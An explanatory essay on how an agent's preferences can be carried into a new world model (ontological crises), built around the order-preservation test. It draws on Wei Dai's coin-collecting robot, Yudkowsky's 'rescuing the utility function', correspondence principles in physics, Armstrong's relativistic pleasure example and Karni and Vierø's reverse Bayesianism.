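# Preserving past preference orderings as a test for carrying values into a new world model

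## What it takes to move preferences from one world model to another

Decision theory describes an agent by its beliefs and its preferences. The preferences are usually defined over things in the agent's world model, so they may no longer refer to anything when the agent adopts a better model. The order-preservation test is one standard for translating them into the new model. Under this test, a translation is correct if the agent still ranks the situations it knew before in the same order.

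### Rankings, utilities and gambles

A world model, or ontology, consists of the situations an agent can represent, how it expects those situations to change, and what it would expect to observe in each. A chess program's world model contains board positions and the moves that lead from one to the next, but not the weather or the opponent's health.

An agent's ranking, or preference ordering, arranges situations from worse to better, with ties allowed. The notation a ≽ b means that the agent finds a at least as good as b. If b ≽ a also holds, the two tie; otherwise a is strictly better. Decision theorists usually want a ranking to be complete, so that the agent can compare any two situations, and transitive, so that a ≽ b and b ≽ c imply a ≽ c. Completeness is the more doubtful condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many philosophers think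 that rationality does not require an agent to have a view on every pair. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill the gaps without breaking any other rule.

A utility function assigns numbers to situations so that better situations get higher numbers and equally good ones get equal numbers. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 represent that ranking, and so do 500, 1 and 0, because a ranking fixes only the order. Averages of these numbers are therefore meaningless. Two equally likely prospects with utilities 2 and 4 average 3, which is higher than the 2.5 average of prospects with utilities 0 and 5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four prospects in the same order, but the second pair now averages 5 and comes out ahead.

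Gambles supply what the bare order lacks. A gamble is a list of situations with a probability attached to each. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used gambles to measure how far apart two situations lie in an agent's esteem. Offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she would as soon have the lottery as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when Cardiff has a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. The zero point and the unit are free, much as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but this ratio of differences comes out the same on either scale:

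(u(Bangkok) − u(Amsterdam)) / (u(Cardiff) − u(Amsterdam)) = 3/4

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists whenever the agent's ranking of gambles is complete and transitive and meets two further conditions. Continuity requires that if b lies between a and c, some mixture of a and c ties with b. Independence requires that mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison never changes which side the agent favours. An agent that meets all four conditions ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities:

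EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Independence and continuity both have well-known critics. Most of the literature on moving values between world models still assumes expected utility, and so do the following sections, except where the dispute affects the argument.

### The change-collecting robot

In December 2012, Wei Dai told a short story about a robot whose world model changes while its utility function does not. The robot roams its owner's house looking for spare change. Its world model consists of everyday objects that obey something like high-school physics, plus people and pets that follow a rudimentary psychology. Coins are basic items in this model, with a shape and a colour but no smaller parts, and the robot's utility function takes lists of such items as input. Then a prankster "upgrades" the world model to modern particle physics. The utility function receives particles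 instead of coins and returns an error, which crashes the program that controls the robot.

Just before the crash, the robot is in an ontological crisis, meaning that it has accepted a world model on which its utility function is undefined. Peter de Blanc (2011) named the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His own example was an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may contain no reference to atoms.

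Ordinary news does not have this effect. If the robot learns that a coin has rolled under the sofa, its old utility function covers the case, because the old model could already represent coins under sofas. The same is true of some changes of mind that seem drastic. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example of such a crisis. Dai disagreed, pointing out that a world of people and matter without gods is the old world with the number of gods set to zero. On the definition above, Dai seems to be right, because the old model could already represent a godless world, and a ranking defined over that whole model already covers it.

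Dai thought that people do face the harder kind of crisis. In the models people live by, pain is a label attached to the person who has it, and selfishness only requires treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. A list of particle positions contains neither label. Dai suggested that people mostly get by because they keep the everyday model and its values, and use physics only where it helps with a prediction. The robot can't do this because it no longer has an everyday model.

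### The order-preservation test

The robot's owner could easily stop the crash by installing a function that gives every arrangement of particles a utility of zero. The robot would then run without errors, but it would no longer have a reason to pick up a coin. So the owner needs a way to tell whether a new function translates the old values or merely replaces them, and an obvious test is to compare its ranking with the old one.

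To make the comparison, the owner has to match situations across the two models. Call the situation in the new model with which the owner identifies an old situation a the counterpart of a, and write it c(a). Let ≽ be the old ranking and ≽′ the new one. The new ranking passes the order-preservation test if, for all old situations a and b,

a ≽ b exactly when c(a) ≽′ c(b).

The old ranking places a at least as high as b exactly when the new ranking places a's counterpart, c(a), at least as high as b's counterpart, c(b). If utility functions u and u′ represent the old and new rankings, then u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when u′(c(a)) ≥ u′(c(b)).

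Suppose the only copper in the house is a single coin made of N atoms, and the old model has only three situations: the coin is in the jar where the robot stores its finds, on the carpet, or out in the street. Suppose also that each situation corresponds to one arrangement of particles, which is a large simplification because countless arrangements amount to a coin in a jar. One candidate for the new utility function subtracts a point for every metre between the coin's atoms and the jar. A second candidate counts the copper atoms inside the house.

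| Situation | Old utility | New utility by distance from the jar | New utility by copper atoms indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the jar | 10 | 0 | N |
| Coin on the carpet | 4 | −3 | N |
| Coin in the street | 0 | −20 | 0 |

The distance function passes the test because it ranks the jar, carpet and street in the old order, even though its values are very different from the old ones. The atom-counting function fails because it ranks the jar and the carpet equally, and the robot used to prefer the jar. A robot with this function would keep coins from leaving the house but would never pick one up.

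The atom-counting function fails only because the condition says "exactly when". Under the weaker condition "if a ≽ b then c(a) ≽′ c(b)", it would pass, since a tie counts as "at least as good". The function that assigns zero to everything would pass for the same reason. The condition must hold in both directions to preserve strict preferences as well as weak ones.

Even the two-way condition does not limit how the new ranking treats arrangements in the particle model that have no counterpart in the old model, such as a coin melted into a puddle or one with half its atoms in the jar and half on the carpet. A ranking of all the new situations that agrees with the old ranking on the counterparts is called an extension of it, and a single old ranking normally has very many extensions. The test also does not check whether the counterparts are correct. If the owner mistakenly swapped the counterparts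 of "jar" and "street", a robot that threw coins out of the window could pass.

### Outcomes, gambles and actions

So far the test has compared outcomes, meaning situations the agent values for their own sake. It can also compare gambles over outcomes, which makes it much stricter.

Suppose the robot can sweep the coin off the carpet with its arm, with an equal chance that the coin lands in the jar or shoots through a vent into the street. Under the old utilities, sweeping is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 and leaving the coin alone is worth 4, so the robot sweeps. Under the distance function, sweeping is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × (−20) = −10 and leaving the coin alone is worth −3, so the robot leaves it alone. The distance function therefore reverses the order of a gamble and a sure thing, even though it keeps the order of the three outcomes.

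The cause is the spacing. The carpet used to lie 4/10 of the way up from the street to the jar and now lies 17/20 of the way up. To pass the test for every gamble over the three situations, the new function must keep the old ratios of differences, that is, u′(c(a)) = k·u(a) + m for some positive k and some m. With the jar at 0 and the street at −20, the carpet would have to be at −12. Preserving the order of the outcomes alone would only require the carpet to be somewhere between −20 and 0.

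Whether it is enough to preserve an agent's ranking of gambles depends on what utilities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) contrasts theorists who treat the utility function as a convenient way to represent preferences with others who think it corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire. On the first view, an agent whose whole ranking of gambles survives has lost nothing that the utility function represented. Someone who holds the second view can reply that two people may rank every gamble alike even though one finds Cardiff wonderful and the other finds it only the least bad option. If so, a translation could pass the test on every gamble and still make the agent's desires much weaker.

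Preferences over actions depend on an agent's beliefs as well as its values. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage modelled an action as a function from states of the world, which the agent does not control, to outcomes. Walking without an umbrella, for example, leads to a miserable walk if it rains and a pleasant one if it stays dry. How good the action is depends on how likely the agent thinks rain is, so an agent can change how it ranks its actions without changing what it values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of a woman who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes it prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well switch brands, even though she dislikes cavities as much as ever.

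A new world model is bound to bring changes of this sort, since people usually adopt one because it predicts better. Suppose the particle model gives the sweep only a one in ten chance of landing the coin in the jar. Even if the old utilities carry over perfectly, the sweep is then worth 1 and leaving the coin in place is worth 4, so the robot should leave it. A test that required the old order among actions would fail the robot for acting on its improved predictions. A test on gambles avoids this by holding the probabilities fixed. It compares an even chance of two old outcomes with an even chance of their counterparts, whatever either model predicts about the robot's arm.

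Actions are hard to keep out of the test, even if they seem like the wrong thing to test, because nobody observes a ranking of outcomes directly. Economists who infer preferences from behaviour start with choices between actions, so a record of what an agent used to prefer mixes its values with its old beliefs about what those actions would do.

A new model can also turn an outcome into a gamble. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the value of a state of affairs is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. "The coin is on the carpet" was a plain outcome in the robot's old model. In the particle model it covers a vast number of arrangements, and if the robot values some of these more than others, the value of the coin being on the carpet depends on how likely the robot thinks each arrangement is. Whether a translation passes can therefore depend on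 which of outcomes, gambles and actions the test covers, and several of the disagreements in later sections result from that choice.

Writers on the problem take four broad views. Some keep old rankings by default, much as a new physical theory keeps its predecessor's correct predictions. De Blanc translates values by matching the structure of the two models. Others keep only the rankings that did not rest on factual mistakes. A fourth group does without a translation or denies that any is correct, a possibility Dai took seriously. The views differ on which new situations count as the old ones, what to do when old situations split or merge, and whether agreement on past choices settles anything about new ones.

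## Keeping old rankings by default, on the model of successor theories in physics

Physicists expect a new theory to reproduce whatever its predecessor got right. Einstein's mechanics replaced Newton's, but the two give almost the same answers for cars and cricket balls, and physicists probably wouldn't have accepted Einstein's if they didn't. Some writers think a new utility function should meet the same standard, so an agent that adopts a better world model should keep its old rankings of familiar situations unless it has a particular reason to change them.

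### Rescuing the utility function

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this view under the name "rescuing the utility function", which became the title of an Arbital article. His principle is that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y the way they felt about X.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with warmth. Imagine that people valued warmth for its own sake, so that they wanted the world to be warm and not just to feel warm. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of jostling particles. People feel nothing in particular when they picture jostling particles, so they might conclude that heat does not exist and that their sense of warmth has always been mistaken. Yudkowsky recommends that they conclude instead that the bath water is as warm as ever, and that its warmth consists of moving particles. Because human feelings are tied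 to the everyday picture of the world, people may need to make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they think about fast-moving molecules.

Anyone who takes this advice passes the order-preservation test. Someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter still does, although they now describe summer air as having faster-moving molecules.

Yudkowsky's main argument is that the despairing response needs a premise that scientific findings do not support. Physicists discovered that heat is not one of the basic ingredients of the universe. That discovery would leave nothing worth caring about only if basic ingredients alone could be valuable, and no experiment on gases can test that. The premise is also strange, because nobody had reason to expect the categories people are born with to match the lowest level of physics. A person who cared only about basic ingredients was therefore nearly certain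 to be disappointed. Someone who had known about molecules from childhood, and had never been told to find them alarming, would probably have grown up valuing warmth without difficulty.

The principle is easier to accept when one can see how the parts make up the whole. People aren't upset to learn that a sock is only threads. It is harder to see heat in moving particles, and harder still to see happiness in neurons or moral responsibility in a chain of physical causes. Yudkowsky cares most about cases like the last two. He thinks the argument is just as good there, even though telling oneself that happiness is present whenever certain neurons fire may feel like self-deception.

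Yudkowsky presents this as a claim about what people should do, and he admits that consistency alone does not establish it. He compares a confused person, who hasn't decided what to make of the discovery, with two possible successors, one who has stopped caring about warmth and one who cares about disordered kinetic energy as people used to care about warmth. Both successors are stable, since neither wants to become the other. The order-preservation test rejects the one who has stopped caring, because that person ranks the warm summer and the cold winter equally, but this only persuades someone who already accepts the test. Yudkowsky therefore appeals to the confused person's existing intuitions. He thinks it doesn't seem sensible to resolve the confusion by ending up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

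A further argument does not depend on intuitions about despair. Suppose an agent could choose today which utility function it will use after its world model changes. If the new function reversed the order of two familiar situations, the agent would some day pick the one it now considers worse. Unless it suspects its present ranking is based on a mistake, it has strong reason to choose a function that passes the test.

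The principle often comes with the slogan "It all adds up to normality." According to LessWrong's *Adding Up to Normality*, the phrase comes from Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Quarantine* and describes explanations that improve our understanding without changing what we already knew to be true. Quantum mechanics, for example, has to account for the world people see around them. The entry also applies what it calls a weaker form of the idea to ethics, in which a moral theory should generally end up explaining why you shouldn't eat babies, rather than why you should. Weakening it is reasonable because a moral judgement that seemed obvious yesterday may have been wrong, while no new theory in astronomy would change the fact that the sun rose.

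### How a new theory recovers an old one

Physicists call this expectation the correspondence principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr's Correspondence Principle* quotes a general version that the philosopher Heinz Post gave in 1971. A new theory should account for its predecessor's success by "degenerating" into it under the conditions in which tests had confirmed the predecessor well. One of Post's favourite examples was the periodic table, an ordering of the elements that stayed the same when quantum mechanics changed what chemists believed about atoms.

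Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, puts Post's principle into a formula:

S* = T(L | Q)

Here L is the new theory, and Q is a condition that restricts it to the old theory's domain, such as "speeds are low". T translates the restricted theory into the old vocabulary. S* is the part of the old theory that tests had confirmed. The order-preservation test has nearly the same structure. It restricts the new ranking to the counterparts of old situations, translates each counterpart back into the situation it came from, and requires the result to match the old ranking. One difference is that the test as defined so far covers every old situation with a counterpart, whereas Post requires agreement only with the confirmed part of the old theory.

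The name "correspondence principle" can mislead, because the physicist Niels Bohr coined it for something narrower. Historians still dispute exactly what he meant, but on one reading his principle says that an electron can jump between two states of an atom only if a matching vibration is present in the classical description of the electron's motion. Textbooks instead use the name for quantum theory's agreement with classical physics in the limit. When Bohr's collaborator Léon Rosenfeld suggested this reading, Bohr protested that such agreement was "not at all a principle" but an obvious requirement.

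When two theories use different terms, a physicist may need extra premises to derive one from the other. The word "temperature" does not occur in the mechanics of particles, so mechanics alone can't yield a law about temperature. The philosopher Ernest Nagel therefore added bridge laws, premises that connect the terms of the two theories, such as one linking the temperature of a gas to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Nagel allowed that a bridge law might state a connection of meaning, a convention that scientists adopt, or an empirical fact.

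When the robot's owner matched "coin in the jar" with an arrangement of particles, the match served as a bridge law. Yudkowsky's principle also needs a bridge law, such as the one that identifies the heat in the bath with the motion of its molecules. To conclude that they should care about that motion, people also need his norm that value follows composition, which physics does not provide.

Thomas Nickles argued in 1973 that scientists use the word "reduction" for two different relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* describes both in detail. In the first, due to Nagel, physicists use bridge laws to explain one theory with another that describes the same phenomena at a different level, as when they explain the behaviour of a gas by its molecules. In the second, they recover an old theory from its successor by taking a limit or making an approximation,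 as when they recover Newton's mechanics from Einstein's for speeds far below that of light. This second relation explains why the old theory worked so well and when engineers can still safely use it.

An agent can face either situation. Learning that warmth is molecular motion is like Nagel's case, because the everyday description of the bath remains true alongside the new one. Moving from Newton to Einstein is like the limiting case, because the old description was slightly false everywhere and badly false at high speeds. The rescue principle fits the first situation better, because in the second there may be no single Y that X turned out to consist of.

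Theories also differ in how much of their vocabulary survives. Physicists kept the concept of temperature after statistical mechanics arrived, although they now think of it differently. Chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to give off, and physicists dropped caloric, the fluid that was supposed to make things hot. The new theories still had to predict that wood burns and that kettles cool. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1956 that even such replacements should count as reductions if the new theory explains every observation the old one explained and does so more systematically. Most philosophers find this criterion too weak because it does not require the new theory to explain why the old one succeeded.

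The Kemeny–Oppenheim standard is not as weak for preferences as it sounds. A person who thought that heat was caloric could keep her ranking of warm and cold days under the new physics without finding anything that resembles caloric. It would be harder if she had valued caloric itself, since the new physics has no caloric.

### How close is close enough

New theories rarely agree exactly with old ones, even in textbook cases. Galileo's law says that a falling body near the ground accelerates at a constant rate. Newton's theory implies that the acceleration is about 0.03 per cent lower a kilometre up. Strictly speaking, the two contradict each other, so physicists can derive only an approximation to Galileo's law from Newton's theory.

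Kinetic energy shows how the approximation works. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, the kinetic energy of a body with mass m and speed v is

K = mc² (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

where c is the speed of light. Expanding the square root as a series gives

K = ½mv² (1 + (3/4)v²/c² + (5/8)v⁴/c⁴ + …)

The factor in front is Newton's formula. The terms in the brackets are corrections that shrink rapidly as v falls. The table compares the two formulas at several speeds. Its last column shows another relativistic effect, how much time passes for a traveller while one year passes for people at rest.

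| Speed | Einstein's kinetic energy divided by Newton's | Traveller's time per year at rest |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner, 250 m/s | 1.0000000000005 | 1 year less 0.00001 seconds |
| One tenth of the speed of light | 1.008 | 0.995 years |
| Half the speed of light | 1.24 | 0.87 years |
| Eight tenths of the speed of light | 2.08 | 0.6 years |

As Hartmann notes, following the philosopher Hans Radder, relativity's formula E = mc² for the energy of a body at rest has no counterpart in classical mechanics, and this energy does not disappear at low speeds. Classical physicists didn't need the formula because they worked with differences in energy, where a constant cancels out. Similarly, a new utility function could include a term that has the same value in every old situation, and comparing old situations would not reveal it.

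Numbers can agree approximately, but an order either survives or it doesn't. So it matters how much of a ranking an approximate translation is sure to preserve. Let u be the old utility function and u′ the new one, and choose the scale of u′ to bring the two as close together as possible. Suppose that u(a) and u′(c(a)) then differ by at most e for every old situation a. If a was better than b by more than 2e, the order is safe, because

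u′(c(a)) ≥ u(a) − e > u(b) + e ≥ u′(c(b))

At worst, the new function lowers the utility of a by e and raises that of b by e. A lead of exactly 2e can therefore shrink to a tie, a smaller lead can reverse, and any old tie can break. The same bound holds for gambles over old situations, because a gamble's expected utility is an average, and an average of errors no larger than e is no larger than e.

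The coin-collecting robot is an example of a large e. The rescaling of the distance function that comes closest to the old utilities of 10, 4 and 0 gives 7.75, 6.25 and −2.25, so e is 2.25 and the bound guarantees only leads of more than 4.5. That covers the jar's leads over the carpet and the street. It does not cover the carpet's lead of 4 over the street, which survives anyway, or the sweep's lead of 1, which the distance function reversed.

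At everyday speeds, relativity disturbs old rankings far less. Consider an agent that counts the seconds for which people are happy. If someone spent an 80-year life on an airliner, her clock would fall less than a thousandth of a second behind clocks on the ground. Switching from one clock to the other can therefore reorder only lives whose totals are within about two thousandths of a second of each other. An agent that insisted on preserving its old ties exactly would have to reject one of the two clocks because of that difference. It seems more sensible to accept both, as physicists accept a successor theory that matches the old one to within the accuracy of any measurement.

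The bound is useless, however, when the new theory approaches the old one unevenly. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, by the philosopher Robert Batterman, illustrates this with two equations containing a small number ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the solutions of x² + x − 9ε = 0 smoothly approach 0 and −1, the solutions of x² + x = 0. In εx² + x − 9 = 0, one solution approaches 9, but the other is about −108 when ε is 0.01, about −1,009 when ε is 0.001, and does not exist when ε is zero. Batterman calls the second kind of limit singular, and thinks singular limits are far more common between physical theories than smooth ones.

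One of his examples is boiling, which thermodynamics describes as a sudden jump from liquid to vapour, while statistical mechanics gives a steep but continuous change for any finite number of molecules. Suppose an agent's old utility function jumps from 0 to 1 at the boiling point, and the new one follows the continuous change. Any continuous function, however steep, must differ from the old one by at least ½ somewhere near the jump. So 2e is at least 1, which is the full difference between the old utilities, and the bound no longer guarantees that the old ranking is preserved.

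Batterman's critics reply that large finite systems behave almost exactly like the infinite ones in which the jump is real. An agent could similarly reply that the two functions may differ only in a tiny range of temperatures, and that its preference for steam over water is secure everywhere else. It would then have to list the exceptions and could no longer rely on a single value of e for the whole ranking.

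The choice of limit can also matter. Textbooks often say that quantum mechanics turns into classical mechanics when the quantum number n, which labels a system's energy levels, becomes very large. *The correspondence principle revisited* (Liboff, 1984) gives two simple counterexamples, a particle in a box and a rigid rotating body. In both, the quantum frequencies approach the classical ones if Planck's constant goes to zero, but not if n goes to infinity. So "agrees with the old theory under the old conditions" can be ambiguous until someone specifies the conditions.

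### Pleasure over time at high speed

Two utility functions can agree almost perfectly on every situation an agent has dealt with and still lead it to act in opposite ways in new ones. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an agent that maximises pleasure over time and believes in Newton's physics, in which time passes at the same rate for everyone. Armstrong thought that when the agent learns about relativity, it might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light or forbid them to move at all, depending on how its values carry over.

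Both outcomes are possible in a simple case. A happy woman lives in a space colony and has eight more years to live by her body's clock. In ten years by the colony's clock, a disaster will kill everyone in the area. The agent can leave her at home or put her on a ship that circles the colony at 80% of the speed of light, where she ages only six years in ten colony years. She is equally happy in either place.

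| Choice | Happy years by her own clock | Happy years by the colony's clock |
|---|---|---|
| She stays at home | 8 | 8 |
| She circles at 0.8c | 6 | 10 |

If the agent counts time on her own clock, it leaves her at home, because the disaster would reach the ship when she had lived only six of her eight years. If it counts time on the colony's clock (coordinate time), it puts her on the ship, because slowing her ageing lets her be happy for all ten years before the disaster. At everyday speeds, both functions agree with the old ranking to within a tiny fraction of a second, so the order-preservation test gives no reason to prefer either.

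Most people would probably say that her own clock is the right one, because her pleasure depends on what happens in her brain, and everything in her brain slows down along with the ship's clocks. That seems a good reason, but it depends on an idea about what pleasure is. An agent whose old values consisted only of a ranking of Newtonian lives would have no such idea.

Under Newton's model, the woman would live eight years whether she travelled or not, so the agent would have ranked the two choices equally. Neither new function preserves that tie, but this does not count against them under the test, because the old situation has no exact counterpart in relativity. She cannot travel at 0.8c while eight years pass on both clocks.

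### What could take the place of experiment

Physicists facing the same kind of choice can run an experiment. Newton's and Einstein's formulas for kinetic energy give practically the same result for airliners but differ by a factor of two at 0.8c, so a physicist can accelerate a particle to that speed and measure its energy. The agent has no comparable experiment to determine whose clock to use.

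Philosophers disagree about whether anything other than the old rankings could serve as data. Those who believe in moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks can treat moral intuitions as fallible observations of those facts, so a reaction to the circling ship would count as new data. Philosophers who deny that such facts exist can still say that the reaction reveals something about the person who has it, but not that it shows one clock is correct for everybody.

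Arbital contains one suggestion for what might play the part of an experiment. Yudkowsky considers several ways of working out what people would want if they knew more, which differ in how much they keep of the moral theories people hold today. He can't predict which of them would have appalling results. Perhaps, he suggests, one person could look at the results and rule out any that horrified them. The page includes the objection that an ancient Greek might have been horrified to learn how little later generations would think of a glorious death in battle, and by this rule would have chosen a future that we consider wrong.

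The objection is good, but limited. Recoil shows that an outcome is far from what the observer values now, which can be because the outcome is worse or because the observer has something to learn. A measurement of a particle's energy does not depend on the physicist's earlier opinions like this. Still, recoil can carry information that a bare ranking lacks. People react to circling ships even though nobody has ever ridden one, but Armstrong's agent has no reaction to consult if it is only a ranking and a rule for maximising it.

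A more basic difference is that no independent observations support the old ranking in the way they support an old physical theory. A new theory has to recover its predecessor's correct predictions because observation confirmed them. Bohr found this requirement obvious. If relativity implied that cricket balls hover, it would be false, whatever anyone thought of Newton. An agent that preserves the old ranking is instead deferring to the predecessor itself.

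Physics has a similar rule, but it is much more controversial. Shaffer (2008), in *Re-formulating The Generalized Correspondence Principle*, argues that people who invoke the correspondence principle usually mean that scientists should keep as much of a refuted theory as they can while removing its conflicts with the data. He finds no adequate justification for this rule in the literature, though he allows that it may be correct. The historical record doesn't clearly support it either. Post claimed that in three hundred years every successor theory except quantum mechanics had recovered its predecessor's successes. Hartmann replies that new theories often lose some of their predecessors' explanations. Radder, in *Heuristics and the generalized correspondence principle*, concludes that the correspondence between theories is mostly mathematical and empirical, covers only parts of them, and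 does not generally extend to their concepts.

If the case for preserving old rankings rested on the example of physics, it would rest on the disputed half of that example. A better argument is that an agent's ranking need not describe anything, whereas a theory of motion tries to describe how things move and can fail. If the ranking is what the agent values, a translation that keeps it is faithful in the way a good French version of a contract is faithful to the English, and nobody needs an experiment to justify keeping the terms. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks moral facts make values correct or incorrect. For that person, the old ranking is more like a theory, and agreement with it is worth only as much as the old judgements were.

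Post's treatment of quantum mechanics shows another way in which values differ from theories. Post had said that theories which fail his principle belong in the wastepaper basket, and because quantum mechanics does not strictly reduce to classical mechanics, he thought it must be incomplete. Most physicists kept the theory. An agent in an ontological crisis has even less freedom than Post did to reject the new model, because it adopted that model on the evidence and can't sensibly discard it for failing to preserve its old ranking. If no translation passes the test, the agent has to change part of that ranking.

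Yudkowsky's principle allows for this, because he offers it only as a starting point that other considerations may override. He accepts, for example, that people might feel differently about the "warmth" of chilli peppers or of fireplaces after discovering that the two are physically different. Understood as a default, the order-preservation test requires anyone who wants to reorder familiar situations to argue for the change. This claim is modest, and fairly secure when the agent has no reason to think its old ranking was mistaken. It doesn't help Armstrong's agent with the ship, because both functions keep the old order and the agent has no old preference between their recommendations.

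## Keeping old rankings when an agent learns of new possibilities

Relativity changed what Armstrong's agent meant by a length of time, but many discoveries only add new possibilities. When Columbus sailed for India, he presumably considered reaching it, turning back, losing ships and drowning, but he could not have listed discovering a new continent. After he discovered one, the old outcomes still meant the same things, and his utility function was undefined only for the new outcome.

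Decision theorists call this "growing awareness." The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) developed the best-known theory of it in *Reverse Bayesianism*, and the Columbus example is theirs. When a Bayesian agent learns a fact, it deletes the possibilities the fact rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. In their theory, an agent that learns of new possibilities adds them and scales down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. The theory includes a formal version of the order-preservation test.

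### The axioms

Karni and Vierø start with a list of actions and a list of outcomes. A state of the world specifies which outcome each action would have. Suppose the coin-collecting robot can sweep the coin or flick it with its gripper, and either action could send it into the jar or the street. That makes four states, including one in which sweeping would send the coin into the jar and flicking would send it into the street. The agent ranks its actions and every bet on the states, where the prizes are outcomes or gambles over outcomes.

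At each stage of awareness, the ranking must satisfy five axioms. The first three are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, with completeness and transitivity counted as one. The fourth, monotonicity, requires that if the agent prefers one prize to another, it also prefers to receive the better prize in any state it considers possible. The fifth only rules out an agent that is indifferent between everything.

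Two further axioms connect the ranking before a discovery (≽) with the ranking after it (≽′). Invariant risk preferences requires that for all gambles p and q over the old outcomes,

p ≽ q exactly when p ≽′ q.

This is the order-preservation test for gambles, where each old outcome is its own counterpart. Awareness consistency applies to bets on states. If any two bets on the old states are extended so that both give the same prize in each new state, the agent must rank the extended bets as it ranked the originals.

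Karni and Vierø prove that an agent satisfies all these axioms exactly when three things hold. It maximises expected utility at both stages. Its new utility function agrees with the old one on every old gamble, once both are on the same scale. And for any two old states s and t that it considered possible, its old probabilities π and new probabilities π′ satisfy

π′(s) / π′(t) = π(s) / π(t).

The last condition is what people usually mean by reverse Bayesianism, and it follows from the axioms. The two utility functions rank the old gambles identically, so they can differ only in their zero and unit. When two extended bets have the same prizes in the new states, those prizes cancel out, which leaves a comparison of bets on the old states. The old and new probabilities must produce the same ranking in every such comparison, so the new probabilities of the old states must be the old ones multiplied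 by a common factor.

### A third outcome for the coin

Suppose the robot discovers that its arm can knock the coin behind the radiator. With three outcomes and two actions, there are now nine states. The robot gives a total probability of 0.2 to two of the new states and zero to the other three.

| What sweeping would do | What flicking would do | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
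| Jar | Jar | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Jar | Street | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Street | Jar | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Street | Street | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Radiator | Jar | – | 0.15 |
| Radiator | Street | – | 0.05 |

Each old state keeps four fifths of its probability, so the ratios between the old states' probabilities stay the same. The robot still values the jar at 10 and the street at 0, and it gives the radiator a value of 2.

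Before the discovery, sweeping was worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and flicking 0.4 × 10 = 4. Afterwards, sweeping is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 and flicking 0.47 × 10 = 4.7. The robot now prefers flicking, although it has satisfied every axiom. This change is reasonable because flicking tends to succeed in the states the robot had overlooked.

The axioms do not determine the radiator's utility of 2 or the probability of 0.2. Karni and Vierø admit that their theory does not predict how probable the agent will find the new states. They argue that ordinary Bayesian theory has the same limitation, because it does not specify what probabilities an agent should start with.

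They apply the same rule to states that an agent could describe but thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls became breeding grounds for the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about both the bowls and yellow fever, but did not think that the bowls could lead to the disease. When an agent learns that such a state is possible, the agent makes room for it by lowering the probabilities of the other states by the same proportion.

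### New possibilities and finer distinctions

The radiator is a possibility that excludes the old ones, but a discovery can also split old possibilities. If the robot learns that it could use a vacuum cleaner to move the coin, each of the original four states divides in two, according to whether vacuuming would put the coin in the jar or the street. A further axiom, projection consistency, requires the agent to treat bets on each pair of new states as it treated bets on the state they replaced. The pairs cover every possibility, so the probabilities in each pair must add up to that of the old state. For example, the first state's 0.30 could become 0.25 and 0.05.

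The philosopher Richard Bradley defends a more general version in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) quotes his view that when new possibilities are incompatible with the old ones, an agent should "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences". When an old possibility splits into more specific ones, Bradley thinks that the earlier description's lack of detail is not in itself a reason for the agent to change its attitude to what was described.

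In Karni and Vierø's theory, only states split, so the jar and the street remain unchanged on the list of outcomes. If the robot discovered that "coin in the jar" covered many arrangements of particles, some better than others, the old outcome would no longer be on the list and invariant risk preferences would not apply to it. So the theory assumes the agent already knows what its old outcomes correspond to in the new model, which is what an agent in an ontological crisis most needs to find out.

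### Counterexamples about evidence

Several philosophers reject the rule about ratios as a general requirement. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a person whose partner claims to be working late but is seen entering the house of the person's best friend. The person concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party, which the person had not thought of. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, so the ratio has changed, and this doesn't seem irrational.

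In their example of a finer distinction, a cinema might be showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. A customer realises that the language could be easy or difficult. She expects easy language because she knows that the owner is simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers. She therefore becomes more confident that the film is a thriller, a change that projection consistency would rule out.

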